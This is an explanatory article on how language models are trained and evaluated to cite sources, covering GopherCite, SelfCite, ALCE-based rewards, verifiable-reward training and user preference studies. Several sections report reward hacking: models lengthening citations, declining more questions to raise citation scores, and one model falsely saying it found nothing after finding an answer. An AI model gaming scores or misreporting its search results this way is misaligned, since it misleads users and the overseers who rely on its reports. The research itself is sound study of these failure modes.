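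Sparrow's percentages count only replies with evidence, so a system can raise its score by citing less often. The prompted model scored 61% when it had to search for every reply and 70% when it could choose whether to search, but in the second case it gave evidence for only 70% of the replies that raters thought needed it.

The full version of Sparrow, with reinforcement learning and best-of-8, agreed with raters about 90% of the time on whether a reply needed evidence. It learned this from comparisons that mixed replies with and without evidence. The test is fairly easy, since it includes 100 conversational questions as well as factual ones. In 7% of cases, raters had asked for evidence and Sparrow showed none, but in about half of those cases they changed their minds after reading the reply. Whether people want a source apparently depends on what the answer says as well as on the question.

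### Wikipedia in the training and the search results

The researchers first tried building SFT examples from Natural Questions, where annotators had marked a short answer to each question and usually a paragraph of a Wikipedia article that contains it. A template could convert these into GopherCite's format without prompting Gopher or asking anyone to rate the results. In preliminary experiments, this produced "poor models with low diversity", so they used Gopher's own filtered answers instead.

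This is mentioned only in a footnote, without figures. It is not good evidence that Wikipedia's text was the cause, because the short answers are often a single name or date and the evidence is usually a whole paragraph, so a model trained on them would learn a narrow way of answering whatever the source. Still, training on evidence that people had marked as correct worked less well than training on answers the model wrote and people approved.

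In a separate condition, the researchers limited the search results to Wikipedia and tested the SFT model on Natural Questions again:

| Pages available | First answer | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 58.3 ± 7.6 | 74.8 ± 6.7 |
| Google Search results | 50.4 ± 7.7 | 80.0 ± 6.1 |

The first answer was better with Wikipedia alone, and best-of-64 was better with the wider web. Perhaps a Wikipedia page is a good first guess for these questions, while 64 attempts benefit from a wider choice of pages. But the differences are nine and six answers out of 115, and either could be due to chance. The questions also favour Wikipedia, because the researchers kept only those for which annotators had found an answer there. The researchers report no result for reinforcement learning with Wikipedia alone.

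This condition changed what the model could read when it answered, so it does not test the effect of what Gopher learned from Wikipedia in pretraining. GopherCite copies its quotations from the prompt, but other researchers have since trained a model to quote Wikipedia from memory.

Wikipedia also shaped the human ratings. For a large part of the Natural Questions data, the software searched only Wikipedia. The published instructions for comparing answers told raters that every quotation came from Wikipedia and told them to assume Wikipedia is always correct. This simplifies the task, since raters only have to compare the quotation with the claim, but most of the comparisons therefore contain no information about which sources people trust.

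### Declining to answer

GopherCite learned during training to answer every question. To let it decline, the researchers added a threshold: if the reward model scores the best answer below it, the software replaces that answer with "I don't know". Raising the threshold makes the system answer fewer questions but gives better answers on average.

When the system attempted only 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions were supported and plausible, up from 80% when it attempted all of them. On ELI5, the figure rose from 67% to more than 80%. The reward score was a better guide to which questions to attempt than the probability the model assigned to its answer.

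Declining to answer some questions also withholds good answers. On Natural Questions, the best system gave 92 good answers and 23 bad ones. If it attempts about 80 questions and 90% of the answers are good, it avoids roughly 15 bad answers but withholds about 20 good ones. On ELI5, where more of the answers are bad, the same calculation shows that it avoids about 23 bad answers and withholds 13 good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unsupported answer would do. When it declines this many questions, GopherCite scores higher than the human answers on Natural Questions, but the human answers had to cover every question.

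The threshold can only filter out problems that the reward model has learned to detect. The model was trained on raters' judgements of support, which don't specifically teach it to give a low score to a false answer with a convincing quotation.

### Supported answers that are false

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using the SFT model with best-of-16. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers supported and plausible. Other raters saw the claims without the quotations, alongside a list of correct and incorrect answers, and judged only 22.2% both truthful and informative. The original Gopher, with a question-answering prompt and no search, scored 21.2%.

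The share of answers that were truthful, whether or not they were informative, fell from 31.0% to 22.4%. The drop came mainly from GopherCite giving fewer uninformative answers, not from it replacing facts with falsehoods. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and about 10% of Gopher's answers were truthful but uninformative. GopherCite almost never gave such an answer, and its share of answers that were both truthful and informative barely changed.

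When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page with the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported. Their comments suggest they knew the claims were not literally true, but the training examples and instructions had not covered advertising or fiction. Clearer instructions could fix some of these cases.

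The requirement to quote creates a harder problem. Probably no web page says that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model has nothing to quote in support of the true answer, while the false answer already has a source. GopherCite can find a correction when somebody has written one. For example, when asked what percentage of the brain people use, it answered "all of it" and quoted an article that debunks the 10% myth.

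TruthfulQA is less of a challenge for newer models. According to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably came close to human performance on a revised version. But better scores do not change what a rating of "supported" measures. TruthfulQA's questions were also chosen to mislead. Irving told Filan that he thought supported but false answers to ordinary questions were quite infrequent, though the team had not made a good estimate. The nearest figure is from Sparrow. In 100 conversations with factual questions, the researchers themselves judged about 80% of its answers true or mostly true.

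A reliable-looking quotation can also come from a poor source. GopherCite's researchers did not filter out untrustworthy pages, and raters in the main comparison saw the page's title but not its address. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge 761,495 citations from ten other models with web search. They found that 30.6% of the citations misrepresented their source, and 27.1% relied on an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Some models did well on only one of these measures. GPT-5 rarely cited unsuitable sources (8.0%) but often misrepresented the sources it cited (42.3%), while a Claude Haiku model cited unsuitable sources more often (30.1%) but misrepresented its sources less (12.3%). Training that rewards support, as GopherCite's did, addresses only misrepresentation.

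Some true claims are also hard to support with a short quotation. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Proving this from sources would require the occupations of every president, but GopherCite can quote only one page. They suggest debate for such cases, where the claim would stand if an opposing model searched for a president who had worked in AI and failed to find one.

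## Automatic checks of citations in place of human labels

OpenAI's raters spent about 3,600 hours comparing answers for WebGPT, and DeepMind's raters compared more than 27,000 pairs for GopherCite. Few research groups can pay for that much work, and it gets slower as the sources get longer. Many groups have therefore used an automatic checker instead of human raters to train models to cite.

The natural language inference model that ALCE uses can check every sentence and every citation separately, as often as training requires. In each reinforcement learning run, Huang and colleagues scored 48,000 sampled answers. At five minutes per answer, half the time a WebGPT comparison took, people would have needed 4,000 hours to score them. The risk is that the language model being trained learns to score well on these checks without becoming more useful to readers.

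### Separate rewards for the answer and its citations

In a 2024 paper, Huang and colleagues used ALCE's scoring rules as rewards. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on ChatGPT's answers to about 3,000 questions from ALCE's three datasets. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a list, and ELI5 has questions that call for explanations. The model received five retrieved passages with each question.

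The training then used three rewards. For correctness, the software added 0.2 for each required fact in the answer and subtracted 0.2 for each one missing. For citation recall, each sentence gained 0.2 if its cited passages entailed it and lost 0.2 if they did not. For citation precision, each citation gained or lost 0.2 depending on whether it helped support its sentence.

The answer about Berlin in the opening section had three supported statements out of four and four useful citations out of five. It would earn 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4 for recall and 0.2 × (4 − 1) = 0.6 for precision. If the list has two facts and the answer contains both, correctness adds 0.4, for a total of 1.4. Deleting the uncited sentence about the Spree would raise the total to 1.6, even if the reader wanted to know about the river.

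The researchers used these rewards in two ways. In rejection sampling, the software builds an answer sentence by sentence. At each step, it samples two continuations of each of eight partial answers and keeps the best eight of the 16. The model then trains on the highest-scoring complete answer. In reinforcement learning, each reward is applied at the closing bracket of a citation, the end of a sentence, or the end of the answer, depending on which of these it scores. A bad citation can then become less likely without the rest of the answer being penalized equally.

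The table gives correctness, citation recall and citation precision, in that order, as percentages on ALCE. All rows except the last are for LLaMA-2-7B.

| Training stage | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 34.2 / 14.1 / 15.3 | 8.2 / 7.5 / 7.7 | 7.8 / 14.4 / 8.9 |
| SFT on ChatGPT's answers | 35.6 / 74.8 / 68.0 | 17.3 / 18.7 / 18.9 | 12.0 / 49.7 / 45.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 36.0 / 76.3 / 72.4 | 18.4 / 17.8 / 19.1 | 11.6 / 51.3 / 51.1 |
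| SFT, then rejection sampling | 40.1 / 76.7 / 74.4 | 16.1 / 18.6 / 19.5 | 11.7 / 58.8 / 55.0 |
| SFT, then both | 40.1 / 77.8 / 76.3 | 16.7 / 19.5 / 20.0 | 11.5 / 60.9 / 60.2 |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 40.0 / 74.7 / 71.0 | 18.3 / 17.7 / 20.6 | 13.5 / 50.9 / 47.6 |

Imitating ChatGPT produced most of the improvement. On ASQA, it raised recall from 14% to 75%, and the rewards added only three points. The rewards helped more on ELI5, where they raised recall by 11 points and precision by 15. They did little for QAMPARI, perhaps because the training favoured full-sentence answers, which the other two datasets have.

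Splitting the reward also helped. On ELI5, the model trained with both methods reached 61% recall and 60% precision with separate rewards, compared with 56% and 51% when each answer received a single total reward.

One weakness is that the same entailment model, an 11-billion-parameter checker called TRUE, scored both the samples in rejection sampling and the final test, so some of the gain may come from sentences that satisfy TRUE in particular. Reinforcement learning didn't have this advantage because it used a smaller checker to save time. On ELI5, rejection sampling added nine points of recall and reinforcement learning added less than two. The comparison is not entirely fair, though rejection sampling may still be the better method.

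The researchers also tested the models on ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions that none of them had trained on. The share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 51.3% after SFT to 66.1% after both kinds of reward training, compared with 57.0% for prompted ChatGPT. The model also wrote fewer sentences, 6,256 instead of 7,293. By these figures, it wrote roughly 400 more supported sentences and about 1,400 fewer unsupported ones, so the improvement came more from leaving out unsupported sentences than from adding supported ones. A separate automatic measure of factual accuracy stayed at about 84%.

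The researchers read 30 answers from the best model and found that 63% of the citation errors were misreadings of the cited passage. For example, when asked which music group Michael Kiske belongs to, the model listed "Kiske", the title of one of his albums. Another 32% were redundant citations, and the rest came from mixing up passage numbers.

### Removing the cited text to see what changes

An entailment checker can't detect post-rationalisation. In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a reward that depends on the cited passage's effect on the model and needs neither human labels nor a separate checker.

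Let $r$ be a statement in an answer, $C$ all the text supplied to the model, and $E$ the sentences that the statement cites. The model has already written the statement, and the software measures how probable the same statement would be with different text in the prompt. The "drop" is the fall in log-probability when the cited sentences are removed. The "hold" is the change when only those sentences are kept:

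$$\text{drop} = \log p(r\mid C) - \log p(r\mid C\setminus E), \qquad \text{hold} = \log p(r\mid E) - \log p(r\mid C)$$

A large drop means that the citation was necessary, and a hold near or above zero means that it was sufficient. Adding the two cancels the term with the full text:

$$\text{reward} = \log p(r\mid E) - \log p(r\mid C\setminus E)$$

Suppose the statement is that the German parliament voted in 1991 to move to Berlin and moved in 1999. One source sentence reports the vote and another reports the move. Given the full text, the statement has a log-probability of −8.

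| Cited sentences | Without them | With only them | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote and move | −20 | −9 | 12 | −1 | 11 |
| Vote only | −15 | −16 | 7 | −8 | −1 |
| Vote, move and nightlife | −20 | −9 | 12 | −1 | 11 |

The reward is clearly higher for the complete citation than for the partial one. But in this example, citing the irrelevant sentence about nightlife doesn't lower the reward, because neither removing it nor keeping it affects the statement. A model can therefore cite extra text in case it helps. The reward is also less useful for facts the model already knows. If the model would write "Berlin is the capital of Germany" without any source, every citation has a small drop, so the reward barely distinguishes the best citation from the others.

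Chuang and colleagues started from a Llama-3.1-8B model that another team had fine-tuned on synthetic cited answers. For each statement, they sampled ten possible citations, excluded most of those that cited more than 384 tokens, and kept the one with the highest reward. This best-of-n step changes only the citations.

They then built preference pairs from 2,000 questions. The two responses in each pair make the same statements and differ only in their citations, with one keeping the original citations and the other using the selected ones. They trained on these pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. Omitting the reference model saves memory, which matters when one example can contain 25,000 tokens of source text, but also removes the term that keeps the model close to its starting point.

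LongBench-Cite tests citations of individual sentences or short ranges in long documents, with GPT-4o as the judge. Averaged over its five tasks, citation F1 rose from 73.8 for the starting model to 77.5 with best-of-10, 77.9 with SimPO, and 79.1 with both. Anthropic's citation feature, running on the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 81.3.

The starting model had learned from answers that a commercial model helped to write. To avoid that, the researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on citations derived entirely from its own probabilities. This version scored 65.7, then 69.9 after SimPO and 71.5 with best-of-10 added. Using labels from a stronger model still raised scores by about eight points.

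Further tests on HotpotQA, one of the five tasks, show that the choice of rejected answers matters a lot. SimPO raised F1 from 64.1 to 71.5, while SFT on the selected answers alone reached 68.4. When the researchers made rejected answers by moving the citations a few sentences at random, F1 fell to 41.6. They suggest that random shifts don't resemble the model's own mistakes, so learning to avoid them doesn't help.

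### Correcting citations and changing the markers

In *FineRef*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to write a draft, label each citation and then write a corrected answer. The labels distinguish citations that don't support their statement from those that support it but are irrelevant to the user's question. Automatic checkers supply the correct labels, and GPT-4o writes the first set of corrections. Reinforcement learning then rewards accurate labels and corrections that improve on the draft.

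On ASQA, with the base model Mistral-Orca-7B, the correction step raised citation F1 from 77.4 to 84.7 and answer correctness from 38.6% to 43.1%. This step makes users wait while the model writes the answer twice. When the researchers removed the label for irrelevant citations, correctness fell by 3.5 points. A check for support alone would approve those citations, so training on relevance too seems to help keep answers correct. Training and testing used different checkers, which makes these gains more convincing than if both had used the same one.

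*C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) changes how the model represents a citation instead of using a checker as a reward. To an ordinary language model, the marker "[2]" is the same symbol whatever document 2 contains. C2-Cite replaces the marker's internal representation with the average representation of the document's tokens. At each step, a small classifier predicts whether a citation should come next. If so, the model cites the document whose representation best matches the current text.

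With Llama3-8B-Instruct, this raised average citation F1 on ALCE's three datasets to 53.2, from 32.8 for ordinary SFT on the same synthetic data. Front, the system from *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, reached 50.3 with DPO. Yu and colleagues report this 2.9-point lead as 5.8%.

The table compares these systems on ALCE. Huang and colleagues' F1 scores are calculated from their recall and precision.

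| System | Base model | ASQA citation F1 | ELI5 citation F1 | ASQA correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | GPT-4 | 71.9 | 46.9 | 41.3 |
| Huang and colleagues, both methods | LLaMA-2-7B | 77.1 | 60.5 | 40.1 |
| Front | Llama3-8B | 72.0 | 51.2 | 42.8 |
| C2-Cite, best version | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 75.3 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| FineRef | Mistral-Orca-7B | 84.9 | 76.3 | 43.1 |

The 2024 system still has higher citation scores than C2-Cite, despite its older base model. However, it was trained on questions from the same datasets as the test, using the same checker that scores the test, whereas C2-Cite was trained on other data. C2-Cite has the most correct answers on ASQA. The studies sometimes used different test questions, so small gaps in this table mean little. FineRef's main claim, an 18% gain over GPT-4, is a relative figure; on ASQA, its F1 is 13 points higher than GPT-4's.

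### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the result, such as a sum with a known answer. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to citations. A statement earns 0.5 if it contains a correct answer from the dataset, and then gains another 0.5 if its citation is correct or loses 0.5 if it isn't. In a second stage, the model also earns a reward for declining to answer when the documents don't contain the answer. The citation reward is only loosely verifiable, since it depends on an entailment model.

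For each question, the model writes eight answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. The researchers tested ordinary models and "reasoning" models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The table shows their results on ExpertQA before and after training. Correctness is an F1 score that counts only facts present in the documents.

| Model | Citation F1 | Correctness | Questions answered |
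|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 → 46.3 | 35.3 → 32.9 | 98% → 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2 → 82.5 | 37.0 → 29.6 | 99% → 29% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 48.2 → 47.5 | 36.2 → 19.3 | 90% → 100% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 40.8 → 52.3 | 39.2 → 33.9 | 82% → 69% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 42.7 → 57.1 | 40.3 → 39.6 | 83% → 53% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, reasoning | 23.5 → 39.4 | 33.0 → 38.0 | 98% → 45% |

Citation F1 rose only for the four models that learned to answer fewer questions. Declining is often right, because many of the questions have no answer in the documents. But the scores before and after training are then computed on different sets of answers, and the second set may be easier to support with citations. Correctness fell for five of the six models.

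The penalty for bad citations also affected refusals. Without it, the models answered nearly every question, including those whose answers were not in the documents. On QAMPARI, Qwen3-8B's score for answering and declining at the right times fell from 68.0 to 22.8. Models also declined when they should not have. In one case, a model concluded in its reasoning that Josef Bican had scored the most goals in world football and named the sources, but then answered that it had found nothing in the search results.

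Later projects extend such rewards to agents that search many pages and write reports. Rewarding only the final answer can discourage citation. In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), 30-billion-parameter agents trained this way cited fewer web pages than they had after supervised fine-tuning, because they learned shortcuts to the answer. The paper remedies this with a reward that also covers the cited evidence.

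*DR Tulu* (2025) is unusual in including cite-worthiness. A language model judges whether each claim without a citation needs one. The claim scores zero if it needs a citation and one if it doesn't, so the sentence about the Spree could go uncited and still score one. However, the model's judgments about which claims need a source may not match the user's.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) uses *CiteGuard*'s test as a reward. Qwen3-4B searches for the missing paper and receives the reward only if it selects the one the author cited. This reward is harder to exploit than an entailment check, but, like the test, it gives no credit for an equally good alternative.

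### How well the checkers agree with people

Peng and colleagues had two people review the automatic labels for 400 test samples from ASQA, and more than 90% of the labels were accurate. The reviewers checked labels the software had already assigned, which probably produces more agreement than labelling from scratch.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, labelled 200 statements themselves without knowing which model had written them, and compared the results with those of a Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters. The citation F1 scores were identical for 81% of statements. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.71. An earlier comparison of GPT-4o, the judge in SelfCite's tests, with human experts on LongBench-Cite found a kappa of about 0.60.

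This is good enough to compare systems whose scores differ by a lot. Training is more demanding, because it repeatedly selects whatever the checker approves. Suppose a checker is right about 90% of good citations and 90% of bad ones. If half of a model's citations are good, 90% of those that pass will be good. If only a fifth are good, as might happen with hard questions, the figure falls to 69%:

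$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 0.69$$

A model that trains on these citations learns from the bad ones too. If the bad ones share a feature, such as a passage that repeats many of the statement's words, the model can learn to produce more of them. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-four experiment, the automatic score rose almost twice as much as the human one, which gives a rough idea of the effect. The later experiments described here include no similar comparison of human ratings before and after training, so it is unclear how much of their gains readers would notice.

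### Raising the score without better evidence

A model can also exploit the scoring rules when the checker makes no mistakes. In the clearest example, SelfCite, the citations chosen by the reward tend to be slightly longer, so a model trained on them can learn to cite more text instead of better text. SelfCite prevents this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until they are as long as the chosen ones. Without this step, F1 on HotpotQA fell to 60.5, below the untrained model's 64.1, and precision fell from 77.9% to 62.9%. The average citation grew from 84 tokens to 153.

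Even with the adjustment, citations grew to 106 tokens. Training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 lengthened them to 195 tokens and eliminated almost all of the gain in F1. The problem was visible in GPT-4o's separate precision score, but a team that watched only its own reward might have missed it.

*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains agents to write and answer peer reviews, sets an explicit limit by penalising a model that makes more than 3.5 citations per source. The reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) is 60% citation F1 and 40% format, so a correctly formatted answer whose citations support nothing could still earn up to 0.4. Its judge is also told to rate a statement as fully supported if "most information" in it comes from the source, so an otherwise accurate sentence with a wrong detail could still get that rating.

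The size of the blocks that a model can cite also affects the score. Wang and colleagues divided documents from the English part of LongBench-Cite into blocks of one to 32 sentences and asked four models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, to cite the blocks. They compared statements only with others that cited a similar amount of text. Scores were lowest with single-sentence blocks and usually highest with blocks of four to eight sentences. Among Llama-3.3-70B's statements that cited eight to 15 sentences in total, F1 was 37 with single-sentence blocks and 67 with eight-sentence blocks. Answer correctness barely changed with block size.

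The researchers conclude that single sentences often leave out context a claim depends on, such as the name a pronoun refers to. That is plausible, but the precision rule also favours large blocks, because a block counts as relevant if any part of it is. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences, and only the second and seventh are relevant. Precision is 25% if the sentences are cited individually, but 100% if they are cited as two blocks of four.

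Wang and colleagues reply that citation recall doesn't have this bias, since the judge reads all the cited text together, and that recall fell at the largest block size in 14 of 16 comparisons. This shows that larger blocks aren't always better, but not how much of the initial improvement is real. For GPT-OSS-120B, precision rose from 31% to 85% between blocks of two and blocks of 16. The study also didn't measure readers' time or accuracy, so its results don't show which size is easiest to check. The models were prompted, not fine-tuned, and had to cite blocks of a fixed size. SelfCite's model can choose a range of sentences to suit each statement, and after SimPO its precision was between 80% and 93% on every task.

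Researchers cannot easily tell how often models exploit these scores. In other areas, they can plant a loophole in a task and count how many times a model uses it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that a citation task offers no place to plant one. Researchers therefore have to infer exploitation from side effects such as longer citations.

### Whether answers get worse

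Huang and colleagues tested the trade-off between correctness and citation quality by removing rewards. When rejection sampling used only the correctness reward, correctness on QAMPARI rose from 17.5% to 23.1%, but citation recall on ASQA dropped from 78% to 50%. With only the citation rewards, citation recall on ASQA rose slightly to 79%, but correctness on QAMPARI fell to 12.6%. Using all the rewards avoided the largest drops in both measures, and correctness on ASQA improved over supervised fine-tuning.

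Sim and colleagues' results show that a correctness reward doesn't always prevent correctness from falling. When they added reinforcement learning to a Qwen3-8B model already trained with SFT and DPO, citation F1 on ASQA rose from 77.0 to 94.9, but correctness fell from 63.2 to 47.6. The researchers suggest that the strict reward led the model to give one or two safe answers when the documents contained more. The test also requires an exact match with the expected wording, so some of the drop may only reflect differences in phrasing.

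SFT can also make answers less correct. Yu and colleagues found that a model trained on answers with citations gave fewer correct answers than one trained on the same data with the citations removed. They think the citation markers interrupt the writing patterns the model learned in pretraining. In SelfCite's version without outside labels, correctness fell from 71.7 to 64.6 after SFT, probably because the training data included no general instructions. SimPO barely changed correctness, which went from 64.6 to 64.7 in this version and from 69.6 to 69.8 in the main experiment. Training on preference pairs that differ only in their citations therefore seems to be a fairly safe way to improve citations.

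### Test passages from Wikipedia

In ALCE, the passages for ASQA and QAMPARI come from a December 2018 snapshot of Wikipedia, and those for ELI5 come from a large web crawl. Huang and colleagues used the same crawl for ExpertQA, so their transfer test had new questions but a familiar kind of source. In LongBench-Cite, HotpotQA is based on Wikipedia, and the other tasks include government reports and Chinese questions.

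Wikipedia is an easy source in some respects, because its articles are edited and tend to state facts in plain sentences. Models have also usually seen these articles in pretraining, which gives them more opportunity to post-rationalise.

Peng and colleagues' transfer tests suggest that skills learned on Wikipedia carry over poorly to the web. They trained Mistral-Orca-7B on either ASQA or ELI5 and tested it on both. The table below shows citation F1 and includes CaLF, an earlier method that repeatedly trains a model on its own answers that pass a checker.

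| Method | ASQA to ASQA | ELI5 to ASQA | ELI5 to ELI5 | ASQA to ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a few examples | 62.6 | 71.7 | 57.7 | 40.4 |
| CaLF | 81.5 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 57.3 |
| FineRef | 84.9 | 81.3 | 76.3 | 59.1 |

A model trained on ASQA, which uses Wikipedia passages, scored 16 to 17 points lower on ELI5 than one trained on ELI5. Training on ELI5 instead of ASQA lowered scores on ASQA by at most four points, and simple SFT scored higher that way. However, the datasets differ in question type as well as source, and learning to explain may prepare a model for short factual answers better than the reverse.

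The datasets also differ in how many of the expected facts retrieval finds. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the five retrieved passages contained 58% of these facts for ASQA but only 9% for ELI5, so a model answering ELI5 questions often had little to cite. Although its passages come from Wikipedia, QAMPARI has the lowest citation scores of the three because its questions often require the model to combine several facts.

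The evidence that SelfCite generalizes is stronger. After SimPO, F1 rose by 7.4 points on HotpotQA, 5.2 on DuReader's Chinese questions and 4.6 on government reports. A high score on ASQA alone is much weaker evidence of how a model will cite ordinary web pages, which can be badly written, contradictory or wrong.

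## What people reward when they compare answers with citations

An automatic checker scores whether a citation supports its statement and little else in the answer. A person choosing between two whole answers may be responding to length, tone, the number of links or a familiar source, and a model trained on such choices learns to produce whatever people chose. Developers can find out some of what drives these votes before training on them by studying two large public collections, one with votes from general users and one with votes from researchers. Results from the two collections differ on whether a citation has to support its claim to win votes.

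### Votes from general users

Search Arena is a website where a user types a question, two anonymous models with web search answer it side by side, and the user votes for the better answer. Between March and May 2025, it collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries and asked for a fact in only about a fifth of their prompts. In the rest, they asked for things like analysis, recommendations or help with a task.

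To find out which features go with winning, the researchers behind *Search Arena* added them to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma z\big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the overall strengths of the two models that wrote the answers, and $z$ is the difference between the answers in some feature, such as the number of citations. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures how strongly that feature is associated with the vote after accounting for the models' strengths. For the number of citations, $\gamma$ is 0.209. If the two models are equally strong and $z$ is 1, the answer with more citations has about a 55% chance of winning (odds of $e^{0.209} = 1.23$ to 1). Because $z$ is normalised, a value of 1 does not mean one extra citation.

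Length mattered more, with a coefficient of 0.334, enough to raise an even chance of being preferred to 58%. The number of citations had its largest effect on requests for analysis and no significant effect on requests for guidance, such as help with debugging. The style of the citation markers made no significant difference.

The type of source an answer cites also correlates with whether people prefer it, even after the researchers controlled for the number of citations. Coefficients were positive for technology sites (0.073), blogs and community platforms (0.061) and social media (0.057), but negative for Wikipedia (−0.071). The Wikipedia coefficient corresponds to a 48% chance of winning against an otherwise evenly matched answer, so the dislike is mild. The Wikipedia category also includes wikiHow and Wikimedia pages.

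After reading some of the losing answers, the researchers suggested that Wikipedia articles are often too long and broad to address the question directly, and are poorly suited to questions about current events. In one example, a user who asked about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages to one that cited Wikipedia. If that explanation is right, users are rejecting answers that are out of date or off topic, and may not object to Wikipedia itself.

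These are personal preferences rather than judgments of quality. Three experts judged 100 of the contests themselves and, excluding ties, agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers point out that some disagreement is to be expected, because only the user knows what they wanted to find out.

### Citations that win without supporting anything

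The researchers also tested whether it mattered if the cited pages supported the claims. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims and label each cited page as supporting its claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so either kind raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

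The figure for irrelevant citations calls for caution because it comes from a small part of the data, and the researchers left out conversations whose cited pages they could not download. "Irrelevant" covers invented connections, pages on a related topic, and claims that go slightly beyond their source, and a user might find some of those pages useful. Longer answers also make more claims, so they tend to have more citations of both kinds. The researchers fitted a version that included length, citation count and source type together, but they reported its effect on the models' rankings and not on these coefficients. They describe the whole analysis as purely correlational.

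But length would probably inflate both coefficients, so it doesn't explain why they are almost equal. A simpler explanation is that few people look at the sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) covers a month of browsing by 900 people in the United States, who clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of their visits to Google's AI Overviews. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), satisfaction stayed high even though users seldom engaged with references. ChatGPT's users engaged with them the most, but hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked on about 12%.

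### Do citations cause trust?

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) separated the effect of citations from the effect of the answer itself by showing 4,927 US adults the same text with and without references. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews and covered nine questions on public affairs. Adding references made participants trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them. The increase was the same whether the references were valid or were broken or invented.

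The effect was significant for three of the nine questions, including whether AI will replace jobs, but not for others, such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Participants also rated single answers rather than choosing between two. Still, the experiment supports a causal reading of Search Arena's votes, in which people approve of an answer somewhat more because it has a citation, whatever the source contains.

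In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the software cut them to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The software found the cited pages by searching for the finished answer. For a random group of participants, it instead reused pages from other people's questions.

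Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance, so most of the benefit came from having any citation. Search Arena's users did favour answers with more citations, but they saw two answers side by side, which makes the difference in number easier to notice.

Ding and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that even random citations increase trust. In their regression, including citations adds 0.394 points and making them random subtracts 0.268, which leaves a gain of 0.13 over no citations. Each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.09, and the true uncertainty is larger because the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people. Li and Aral's experiment provides much better evidence on this point.

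The penalty for random citations is puzzling too. Participants saw only a number in brackets unless they hovered over it to reveal the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. In the rest, a random citation looked exactly like a valid one. Checking would have to lower each checked answer's score by almost three points to lower the overall average by 0.268, but checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55. At least part of the penalty probably comes from chance differences between the groups.

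People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Checking may reduce trust, or people may check when they are already suspicious. The researchers compared each participant's ratings for the three questions before a check with those for the three after it. They found no significant change, even when the check had revealed a random page, so the experiment provides no evidence that checking changes how much people trust the system afterwards. But a "check" here meant briefly seeing an address, and reading the page might have had a greater effect.

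### Votes from researchers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a similar site for questions about scientific literature. The first voters were 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. Both models receive the same passages, up to 30, from a search of scientific papers. The software removes formatting and moves citations to the ends of sentences so answers look alike. The site has collected more than 20,000 votes.

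The votes are fairly consistent. When a second researcher from a similar field judged 400 of the comparisons, they agreed with the first researcher 82% of the time. Researchers who judged the same comparison again at least two weeks later repeated their choice 94% of the time.

The number of citations had a coefficient of only 0.039, which raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest to 51%. Zhao and colleagues then had OpenAI's o4-mini label each citation in 3,000 votes. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, which raises the chance to 54%, and citations that were irrelevant or contradicted the answer had one of −0.154, which lowers it to 46%. Researchers, unlike Search Arena's users, tended to vote against answers with bad citations.

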